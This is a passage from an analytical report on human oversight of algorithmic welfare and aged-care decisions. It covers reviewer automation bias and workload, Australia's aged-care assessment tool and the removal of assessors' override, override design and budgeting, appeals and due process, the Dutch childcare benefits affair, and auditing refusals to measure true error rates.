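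A flag that states the reason for doubt, such as "The payslip and the tax record differ by $400", saves time by showing a reviewer where to look. The SNAP simulation suggests that such flags can greatly reduce the work of checking. But Green reports that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so a reviewer who has settled the $400 difference may overlook an error that wasn't flagged. An agency should keep some time for reading files without flags.

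Disagreeing with the software shouldn't be harder than agreeing with it. If a reviewer has to write a justification for every override but can accept a result with one click, then on a busy afternoon they will mostly click. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that incentive, at the cost of perhaps a minute per case. Allegheny's rule on supervisors' approval was a barrier of this kind, although staff still declined to investigate about a third of the reports it covered. (The legal power to change a result is a separate matter.)

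Agencies also need to know whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes, and they can't learn this from the rate of agreement. Reviewers who accept 98% of results may not be checking them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. Some official guidance nevertheless treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

A benefits agency could test its reviewers by putting invented files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security services already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50 invented files, the detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. The files also give reviewers more practice at spotting mistakes. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, someone who checks 20 files a day sees a real mistake only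 about once a week.

However, the invented mistakes have to resemble real ones. A need that the form doesn't ask about is harder to plant than a wrong date of birth, so the test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real mistakes. Reviewers may also resent the test if managers use the results to punish people.

### Twice the referrals with the same staff

Reviewers need time to catch the system's mistakes. If staff have H minutes a day for reviews and N cases arrive, each case gets H/N minutes.

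Suppose 20 reviewers each have six hours a day, or 7,200 minutes in total, and 360 referrals arrive each day. Each case gets 20 minutes. If the agency then widens the range of cases it refers and the number doubles to 720, each gets 10. If opening and reading the file takes 8 minutes, the time left for checking falls from 12 minutes to 2, a cut of 83%. A reviewer who could previously ring an employer would no longer have time to do so.

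If the agency instead kept the 20-minute standard, it would finish only half of each day's cases. After a month of 20 working days, 7,200 people would be waiting, and clearing the backlog would take another month even if no new cases arrived.

Reviewers would probably check some cases properly and sign off the rest without a proper check. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and a quick signature takes 2, they can do 320 proper reviews and sign off another 400 cases a day. That is fewer proper reviews than before the referrals doubled, because the signatures take time. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the 400 would almost certainly count as solely automated decisions. The agency would have to let those claimants contest the result and have a person intervene, which would bring some of the cases back to the same 20 reviewers.

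## Giving staff the authority to override a result

Reviewers need the authority to correct mistakes as well as the time to find them. In Australia, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has, since 1 November 2025, set how much help older people get under Support at Home, the government's home-care programme. An assessor can spend up to three hours with a person and conclude that the software has set the wrong level of care, but has no power to change it.

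### From an interview to a funding level

The process has four steps:

1. An assessor interviews the person, usually at home, and fills in 13 sections on subjects such as health, social support and living conditions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work* explains that the tool includes 11 validated health tests.
2. A classification algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels, direct them to a separate home support programme, or find them ineligible for ongoing help.
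3. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.
4. An official called an assessment delegate checks the file and issues the decision.

The three layers of the classification algorithm cover, in order, what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities.

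Assessors can also write notes in their own words, but these don't affect the funding level or priority. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the notes help assessors draw up a support plan afterwards. Under this system, the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems would have a note on file, but it wouldn't increase their funding.

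Because there are two algorithms, a person can get the right level of care and still get it too late. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the tool assigned him. Staff with authority to change only his funding level could not have shortened that wait.

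### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played older people. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised the same power at launch. But officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

Many assessors may have learned of this only at the last minute. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, includes talking points for phone calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. The department planned to publish the new manual the same day, and described the change as clarifying when assessors could use the override.

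The override function still exists, but assessors may use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department's legal reason was that the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and don't let assessors choose a different level. This explains why officials couldn't allow such overrides, but not why the government wanted rules that forbid them.

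Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that they check whether the assessor has used the tool properly. She said the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that since June 2026 a delegate has also been able to return a finished assessment for the assessor to correct errors, but only once.

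When staff aren't allowed to override a result, they still have one informal way to change it. An assessor who thinks the level is too low can record "needs a lot of help" where "needs some help" would be more accurate. Unlike an override, the exaggerated answer doesn't show that anyone has used their judgment, so a ban on overrides could make discretion harder to see without removing it.

### The department's case

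The department mainly argues that money for aged care is limited and that people with the same needs should get the same share. Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of approvals in 2024–25 were for level four, the highest of the old levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also argued that some people received more than they needed, and recipients had accumulated $4 billion in unspent funds.

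The concern about consistency is reasonable, since disability examiners in the United States also varied widely in their decisions. But Pugh's figures are weaker evidence than the American study, because they don't adjust for differences in people's health. The unspent money could partly reflect a shortage of carers, or people saving for a bad month. Pugh's figures also describe assessors who had wide discretion in every case, which is very different from letting assessors depart from a formula in a few. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* accepts that the old system may well have misallocated $4 billion, but objects that fixing this alone doesn't give people a system they can understand and contest.

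The department also says the formula is based on a lot of data. It collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023, and used more than 200,000 from 2024–25 to adjust the classification algorithm. But Liao reports hearing evidence that the algorithm "was never trialled" before the launch. Both statements may be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for building the algorithm. Testing the finished algorithm would mean comparing its results with experienced assessors' judgments of the same people, or checking later whether people could manage at home on the level they got.

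Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, gave reasons for caution. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, had taken the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because the others didn't meet the criteria. Few had taken the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. The consultants thought it prudent to run a classification system for a time before letting it affect funding. They also said that the possibility of a human making the final funding decision was an important consideration in forming their opinion. They had not examined whether the system was good enough to do without one, so their review can't justify removing the override.

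Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 health tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Whether they compound depends on how the algorithm combines the test results. Random errors partly cancel out when a formula adds scores together, but in a flowchart a single wrong answer can send someone down the wrong branch. The article's more serious criticism is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

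### Reviews, complaints and the Ombudsman

People who disagree with their funding level can ask the department to review it. They made 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Liao gives the outcomes for most of the 606 requests the department had finalised. The department confirmed the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

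The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either confirmed or changed. People mostly ask for a review when something looks wrong, so this doesn't mean that the tool is wrong 59% of the time. A change may also correct a mistaken answer rather than a fault in the formula. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, according to Aged Care Insite. Review requests amount to less than 1% of that number, but they leave out people who accept a bad result or don't recognise it as one.

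The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the main finding, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors couldn't replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public couldn't find out how answers turned into results. The department also hadn't complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people seek review, and the other on having a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

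The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it "is not a black box model". The official noted that the published rules covered the first two layers but not the equations behind the third. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

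The Ombudsman also noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, or how often people got a wrong one. Without a known error rate, the case for an override is that when an assessor finds a wrong result even though every answer is accurate, neither the assessor nor the delegate can correct it.

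### Parliament and the government respond

The Senate had already tried to restore the override. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require more transparent decision notices, and allow anyone assessed since the launch to get a backdated reassessment. Ageing Australia, an industry association, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results.

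Before the vote, the government offered human intervention in "outlier" cases. By late October the bill had not changed the law, and assessors still had no authority to replace a result. In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that faulty scoring was delaying care and forcing people into hospitals or residential care too early.

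The Ombudsman had also recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Liao writes that assessors using this process can change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

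### Five ways to design an override

An agency that wants to allow overrides has several options, and it can combine them.

| Design | Cost to the agency | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Almost no staff time | Results depend on the assessor, and nobody learns why they differ |
| With written reasons | A few minutes per override | Busy staff accept wrong results, or paste in a stock phrase |
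| Capped | Keeping count and deciding whom to help | People who come after the cap is reached get nothing |
| Approved by a senior officer | Senior staff's time | Requests wait for someone who has never met the claimant |
| Only in exceptional circumstances | Little, because few cases qualify | Ordinary mistakes stay uncorrected |

Suppose an agency decides 500,000 cases a year and its staff would override 5% of them, or 25,000. If writing a reason for each override takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 4,200 hours a year on it. If a senior officer's approval takes 45 minutes, approvals would take 18,750 hours, the work of about 12 full-time employees. If each override adds $10,000 a year to someone's care, the extra care would cost $250 million. The paperwork costs very little by comparison, so an agency that objects to overrides because of their cost is objecting mainly to paying for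 the care.

Requiring senior approval can still do harm by causing delays. If the agency has only six senior officers to handle requests, about half will remain unanswered at the end of the year. In Australia, sending doubtful cases for a complete second assessment would probably be worse, because about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

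Allowing overrides only in exceptional circumstances costs the government the least and helps the fewest people. If assessors think that 5% of results are wrong but only 1% count as exceptional, 20,000 people a year are left with a result that their assessor considers wrong. Defining "exceptional" is also difficult, because the hardest cases are often the ones nobody thought to list. On 3 June 2026 the Australian government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Someone with a rarer disease that progresses just as fast still has to wait for a separate pathway. A general test, such as the Ombudsman's "clinically inappropriate", would cover both, but staff would interpret it in different ways.

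For home care, it would probably be sensible to ask for a short written reason for every override and a senior officer's approval only for large increases. An increase from level 3 to level 4 would then take effect at once, while one from level 2 to level 7 would need approval first.

### Favouritism and broken budgets

The strongest objection to overrides is that staff could use them to favour some people again, which the formula was meant to prevent. Housing staff in Boston used a rule for emergencies in a similar way, to get favoured applicants into the projects they wanted.

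Allowing overrides means that some outcomes depend on which assessor handles the case, but fewer than under full discretion, because every assessor starts from the same formula. Suppose the strictest assessors override 2% of results and the most generous override 8%. Replacing one of the strictest with one of the most generous would change the outcome for 6% to 10% of people, depending on how often the two would override the same results. That is unfair to those people, but the agency has to weigh it against all the wrong results that no one could correct without overrides.

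A record of overrides also makes some favouritism easier to detect. If assessors override 5% of results on average, an assessor with 400 cases should have about 20 overrides, and 60 would be far too many to explain by chance. An assessor with only 40 cases has about a 1.4% chance of making six or more overrides by chance. Among 1,000 such assessors, about 14 would do so without favouring anyone, so a manager should read an assessor's files before accusing them of favouritism.

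Comparing override rates won't expose an assessor who overrides 5% of results but only for people with confident, well-educated children. The agency also has to compare who benefits, and should ideally have a second assessor review a sample of cases without knowing what the first decided. Discretion doesn't always increase unfairness. In Allegheny County, staff appear to have narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced.

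The budget problem is harder to avoid. The Senate's bill would let assessors correct only results that understate a person's needs, so overrides could raise spending but never lower it. This would protect people from an assessor who wants to cut their care, but either taxpayers would have to cover any extra spending or other people who depend on the same budget would receive less.

An agency could make this trade openly by, for example, setting aside 2% of a $5 billion budget for overrides and reducing everyone's standard support to match. A person with ten hours of care a week would lose 12 minutes, and the $100 million set aside would pay for 10,000 overrides at $10,000 each. Staff in the example above wanted to make 25,000, so they would have to decide which ones matter most.

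### When to use a scarce override

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, two homeless households arrive in each period and only one place is available. The standard rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. When the other household would benefit more, the caseworker can use an override to give it the place instead. The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits. The caseworker sees this gain before deciding, but doesn't know which households will arrive in later periods.

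The best policy is to use an override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it:

threshold = expected future benefit with the override still in hand − expected future benefit without it.

A caseworker might have one override to use across two periods. Each period has a 50% chance of bringing a case in which an override would help, and the average gain in such a case is 10. Saving the override for the second period therefore gives an average gain of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is the threshold for using it in the first. A gain of 7 justifies using it in the first period, but a gain of 3 doesn't. In the second period the threshold is zero, because an unused override has no value afterwards.

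The caseworker should be choosier when more time is left. If gains in useful cases are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the threshold is 5 with two periods left, 7.8 with three and 9.7 with four. An awkward feature of any cap is that the outcome can depend on when a household arrives, even when the caseworker does everything right. Here, a household with a gain of 6 gets the place if it arrives with two periods left but not with three.

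How often a caseworker should use the override depends on how unequal the gains are. In each row of the table, the average gain in useful cases is 10 and the threshold with two periods left is 5.

| Gains in useful cases | Chance of using the override in the first period |
|---|---|
| Always exactly 10 | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 20 | 37.5% |
| Nine in ten are worth 2, one in ten is worth 82 | 5% |

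When a few cases matter much more than the rest, the caseworker should save the override for them. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains doesn't affect these rates if the shape of their distribution stays the same. If every gain in the table were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be too, and the percentages would not change. An agency therefore can't conclude from a low override rate that overrides do little good. In the last row, staff use the override in only one of every 20 first periods, but they gain 82 each time.

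In the model, caseworkers measure gains correctly and care only about total welfare, so it can't be used to answer the objection about favouritism. An override in the model also takes a place from the more vulnerable household, which many people would oppose even if total welfare rose. In Australian aged care, an override would usually correct a mistaken estimate of a person's own needs. That is easier to defend, although any extra care still has to be funded.

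### What caseworkers did in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues then compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. They had to reconstruct the standard rule from past placements, using decision trees, a method that finds if-then rules in data. They counted departures from the reconstructed rule as overrides.

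Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently left it, and made fewer overrides towards it when it was congested. This fits the model, in which an override has less of a downside when places are open. The override rate was also highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, as would be expected if caseworkers had a limited number of overrides and most overrides brought similar gains.

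Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain the Monday peak more simply. The link with free places is more convincing, but caseworkers may just fill empty beds without thinking about how many exceptions they have left. Some of the "overrides" may also be ordinary decisions based on facts missing from the reconstructed rule. And the timing of overrides can't show whether the households they helped did better than the ones passed over. Still, the records suggest that a household's chance of an exception depends partly on when it arrives.

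### Learning from overrides

Each override is a report from someone who has met the claimant and thinks the rule produced the wrong result. To use these reports, an agency has to record the original result, the new one, the answers behind them, the reason for the change and who made it. It can then look for groups in which overrides are unusually common. The problem may be the assessor if one person accounts for most of them, but it is more likely to be the rule if assessors in several offices keep changing the same kind of result.

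Such patterns can show up quickly. Suppose staff override 4% of all results, but 7 of the first 20 for people with motor neurone disease. If the usual rate applied to this group, the probability of seven or more overrides would be less than 1 in 100,000. Even if the agency checked a thousand diagnoses this way, a false alarm this strong would be unlikely. Australia introduced its pathway for the disease seven months after the launch, following public complaints. If assessors had been allowed to override results, a log of their overrides might have revealed the problem within weeks.

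Once the agency knows about a fault, it can help people whose assessors didn't notice it. If 200 people have the same diagnosis and staff overrode 70 of their results, the agency can reopen the other 130 cases and then correct the formula. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many individual scores, apparently without realising that the tool's database queries were broken, so a log of overrides could have helped them. The agency can also use the log to decide which exceptions are common enough to justify their own rule and which staff should continue to handle one at a time.

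Automation bias will lead staff to accept some wrong results, which won't appear in a log of overrides, so the agency also needs to re-examine a random sample of results that nobody overrode. Staff can also share a prejudice, and if that causes a cluster of overrides, the agency shouldn't build the prejudice into the formula. Under the Senate's bill, assessors could record only results that were too low, so the log would contain no evidence of the formula giving people too much.

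Staff also have to believe that an honest entry won't get them into trouble. The Australian department asks assessors for a reason whenever they use the remaining override function, and it planned to monitor that use regularly. The monitoring was meant to find uses that broke the guidance, which the department would raise with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. This gives assessors good reason to accept the result and say nothing. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome, the department's officials couldn't answer.

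## Appeals, corrections and uncounted errors

In Australian aged care, neither the assessor nor the delegate can replace a wrong result, so the older person has to ask for a review. Many systems similarly rely on claimants to find mistakes that software and staff have missed, often just after they have lost their income or their carer.

### What it takes to put a decision right

A claimant needs several things to get a wrong decision changed, and any of them can be missing.

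| What has to happen | How it has failed |
|---|---|
| The claimant learns of the decision | Michigan sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked |
| They get reasons they can understand | An assessor in Arkansas could only point to what the computer showed |
| They see the data and method behind the result | Idaho called its budget calculation a trade secret |
| They can add evidence | Australians needed payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep |
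| They have support in the meantime | Many Arkansans lost home care before they could appeal |
| The person deciding is free to differ | Australia's aged care delegates can return a file but not change the result |
| The agency corrects similar cases | Staff in Allegheny County corrected single scores without noticing the fault behind them |

The first six steps must all work for the claimant to win. If each works for 90% of the people an agency has wrongly refused, and the failures are independent, 53% (0.9⁶) get the decision corrected. At 80% each, only 26% do. In practice the same people probably fail at several steps, which raises the share of decisions corrected but concentrates the remaining errors on those who cope worst with paperwork.

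Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on giving people reasons for decisions, but Stewart argues that a reason is little use to someone who can't test it. A claimant told that their income was too high still needs to know which deposits the bank counted. Stewart reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithms, in fields from housing to criminal justice. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't show that access causes success.

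Stewart proposes letting people change an input to see whether the result changes, without showing them the program's code. In Arkansas, where the software ignored diabetes, such a test could have let a diabetic claimant change the diabetes answer from yes to no and see that the hours of care stayed the same. But people could also learn which answers bring more care and exaggerate them. For high-risk decisions, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests, though claimants would then have to find one.

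Sometimes even the agency can't get the evidence. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) describes a British council whose supplier kept the reasons for its fraud risk ratings confidential. Staff couldn't tell why one applicant was rated high risk and another low, so they couldn't have explained the ratings to applicants either.

### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered whether New York City could stop someone's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The city already required a caseworker to discuss any doubts with the recipient and a supervisor to agree that payments should stop. The recipient then got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could put their case to that official only in writing. Anyone who won the later full hearing got the missing money back.

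Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that a hearing after payments had stopped was too late. A person on welfare may have nothing else to live on while waiting, and looking for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. The court therefore required a hearing before payments stop. It can be informal, but the recipient must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial and must state the reasons and the evidence. Brennan thought written replies were unrealistic for most recipients, and he didn't think the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against a recipient could safely present the recipient's side.

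The city objected to the cost. Brennan accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings, but thought that prompt hearings could limit the amount. Suppose 100 people contest a termination, 40 of them are still entitled, the benefit is $600 a month and a hearing takes two months to arrange. Paying everyone in the meantime gives $72,000 to people who aren't entitled, and stopping everyone's payments withholds $48,000 from people who are. Continuing payments does less harm if a dollar withheld is more than 1.5 times as bad as a dollar overpaid. If a hearing takes two weeks, both sums fall by about three-quarters, so faster hearings help whether the agency continues or stops payments.

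*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited the principle. The court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing because, as FindLaw explains, these benefits don't depend on financial need, and doctors' reports and questionnaires already gave some protection against mistakes. Courts now weigh what the claimant stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Assessing the risk of error properly requires knowing how often the existing procedure goes wrong, and few agencies measure that.

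### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents could appeal throughout the childcare benefits affair, but for years appealing did little to help them. The tax authority pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents had to show that they had paid the whole bill, including their own contribution. If they couldn't account for part of it, the authority often ruled that they were entitled to no benefit for that year.

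Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000 of it, and the parents can prove payments of only €11,500. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit to 11,500/12,000 of €10,000, or €9,583, so they would repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule that officials applied, they would have had to repay all €10,000. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused, often wrongly, of intent or gross negligence. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

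Officials used an algorithm to choose only some of the families in what people often describe as an algorithm scandal. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials couldn't see why an application had scored highly. Officials chose other families because they suspected the families' childminding agency of fraud, and they sometimes stopped payments to these parents without assessing each family.

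| Stage | What went wrong | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | Foreign applicants got higher risk scores, and whole groups of parents came under suspicion | The model and its designers, and investigators |
| Checking | Officials demanded too many documents or stopped payments without an individual assessment | Officials |
| Setting the debt | A small fault could cost a year's benefit | Officials' reading of the law, which the courts upheld |
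| Collecting | Families couldn't spread the repayments | Officials |
| Allowing for hardship | The law left too little room for it | Ministers and parliament |

If the authority had picked families at random instead of using the model, those with a missing receipt would still have owed the full year's benefit. If it had kept the model but used a proportionate rule, foreign parents would still have faced discriminatory checks, but many of their bills would have been in the hundreds of euros. The law and the people who applied it were therefore mainly responsible for the enormous debts, though the model helped determine which families faced them.

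The official criteria for compensation are consistent with this. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias, none of which refers to a risk score. The signs include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, not asking for missing information, and cutting the benefit for the slightest irregularity.

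By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints from parents in the affair. It found indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These parents chose to complain, so the rulings don't show how common discrimination was.

### The courts and the missing room for hardship

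The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate benefit. In 2021 it admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Before the change, a parent could have a lawyer, written reasons and an impartial judge and still lose, because the judge applied the same rule as the tax authority. The safeguards in *Goldberg* work best when the dispute is about the facts or how a rule was applied, and help much less when the rule itself is too harsh.

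In 2020 parliament gave officials more room to reduce disproportionate demands. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed hardship clauses for automated decisions 18 years earlier. These clauses suit rare cases better than common ones. If 30,000 families owe too much because of one bad rule, and each hardship request takes three hours of staff time, the agency would need 90,000 hours to handle requests from all of them, and any family that didn't ask would get no help. Changing the rule would help every family and leave the clause for unusual cases, such as a parent who lost every receipt while fleeing a violent partner.

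### What redress has cost

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the ministry had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each of them is due at least €30,000, and awards averaged €40,418 and totalled about €1.8 billion. But the budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about €270,000 per recognised parent. Besides the awards, the budget covers costs including debts, further damages, payments to children, help from local councils and almost 1,900 full-time staff.

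The ministry used a quick check first and then a full assessment, in which parents could tell their own story. A third of everyone recognised, about 14,740 parents, failed the quick check but passed the full assessment. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the quick check. Many of them may have had weak claims, but the figures can't show how many were victims.

Claims for further losses, such as a home or a business, have moved much more slowly. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was one of the officials who warned about the injustice early on, as a government lawyer. In July 2026 she wrote that the commission handling these claims would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish. The government has therefore introduced standard amounts for most losses and kept individual calculations for complicated ones, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026),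 the lower house of parliament.

Parents can now enter their losses on a website, which can lead to an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to keep the government's end-of-2027 deadline within reach. In October the government sent parliament a bill with clearer steps and time limits, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026). The government will probably miss the deadline anyway, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

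The newspaper NRC reported in June that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims of the benefits scandal, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That would be almost half of everyone recognised as a victim, and the payments to them would total at least €600 million. Officials had ignored internal warnings, and help for real victims took longer as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

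The dispute is partly about missing replies. A parent could qualify because the tax authority couldn't show it had written to them before stopping their benefit. Postal records now exist, but Palmen says they show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. Parents could also qualify on several grounds at once. Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, and refuses to reopen the cases because the government promised parents they could keep the money.

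That is a good reason to leave the awards alone, but it doesn't show that NRC's figure is wrong. Palmen says checking the figure would mean repeating the full assessment for every parent. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong awards to within five percentage points, provided nobody in it could lose money. The estimate would be less reliable if many parents refused to take part, and some would find reassessment distressing even if they couldn't lose money.

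### Why successful appeals don't measure accuracy

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 2,000 appeal and all of them win, the agency sees 100 errors and may report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 20%. In general, the share of refusals that end in a successful appeal is

true error rate × share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

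The agency observes only the product, which is consistent with very different error rates. All appeals in this table succeed.

| Wrongful denials per 10,000 refusals | Share who appeal | Successful appeals | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the agency has made appeals harder and its record appears to have improved. A court that accepts a bad rule has a similar effect, since few appeals then succeed. The success rate among appeals is no better as a measure, because it reflects who appeals more than how many refusals were wrong. If 160 of the 8,000 people whom the agency correctly refused also appeal and lose, the success rate is 100 out of 260, or 38%.

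Such figures can differ widely within one programme, as they do in the Dutch redress scheme. An independent committee checks planned refusals, and in 2025 it disagreed with slightly more than 3% of them. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, the agency upheld 37% at least in part. Almost half of all completed objections ended without a decision, often because the parent and the agency had settled. The 3% and 37% figures cover different people and different questions, including the amount of an award, so both can be accurate, but neither is the scheme's error rate.

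How many people appeal also depends on how much help they get. In the third quarter of 2025, 18% of Dutch parents objected to their full assessment. They could get a free lawyer, and after what had happened to them they had little reason to trust the first answer.

### Mashaw's case for managing the whole caseload

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar argument in his studies of American disability insurance. As Daw and colleagues summarise it, appeals are burdensome and reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Fairness, accuracy and speed therefore depend on how well the agency manages all its cases, which Mashaw called the "management side of due process". An agency should monitor its decisions continuously instead of waiting for complaints.

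In *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, Simon identifies a related limit in *Goldberg*. The ruling's idea of fairness centres on people who bring claims for themselves, in a process separate from ordinary administration. When a recipient wins a hearing, their payments are restored, but the office does not then have to look for others with the same problem.

The main weakness of Mashaw's approach is that claimants generally can't enforce good management. *Holmes v. Knodell* suggests that courts occasionally can, since the judge found that an overloaded call centre violated due process. An agency under financial pressure can also choose measures that make it look good, as Robodebt's managers did when they counted completed reviews and money saved. Random audits can't replace hearings, because an audit won't get a claimant the money to pay this month's rent.

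### Auditing refusals as well as payments

The agency can estimate its true error rate by re-examining a random sample of refusals and closed cases, whether or not anyone appealed. If it re-examines 400 of the 10,000 refusals and finds 80 mistakes, the true error rate for refusals is probably between 16% and 24%. At three hours per case, this takes 1,200 hours, compared with 30,000 for all the refusals.

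The audit sample has to include people who missed a deadline or an interview, or it will leave out many entitled claimants. Auditors should also contact the claimant, because rereading a file won't reveal a foot problem that was never recorded. To limit automation bias, auditors should reach their own conclusion before seeing the original decision.

Auditors of American food aid already check both payments and refusals, but only payment errors carry a financial penalty. Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits and cuts its payment error rate from 6.5% to 5.5%, avoiding a charge of 5% of benefits, or $50 million. If it does this partly by refusing 5,000 eligible households with confusing earnings, each due $2,000 a year, those households lose $10 million a year and the state pays no penalty for refusing them. Daw and colleagues add that the formal audits don't measure how many otherwise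 eligible households fail to complete an application.

The federal government could estimate the benefits lost through wrongful denials and count them alongside payment errors. States would then gain nothing by refusing claims they are unsure about. These losses would be harder to measure accurately than payment errors, because a refused household's file often lacks the facts needed to calculate its benefit. States that already face large penalties would also object to a new one, so a smaller penalty based on a rough estimate might be a reasonable start.

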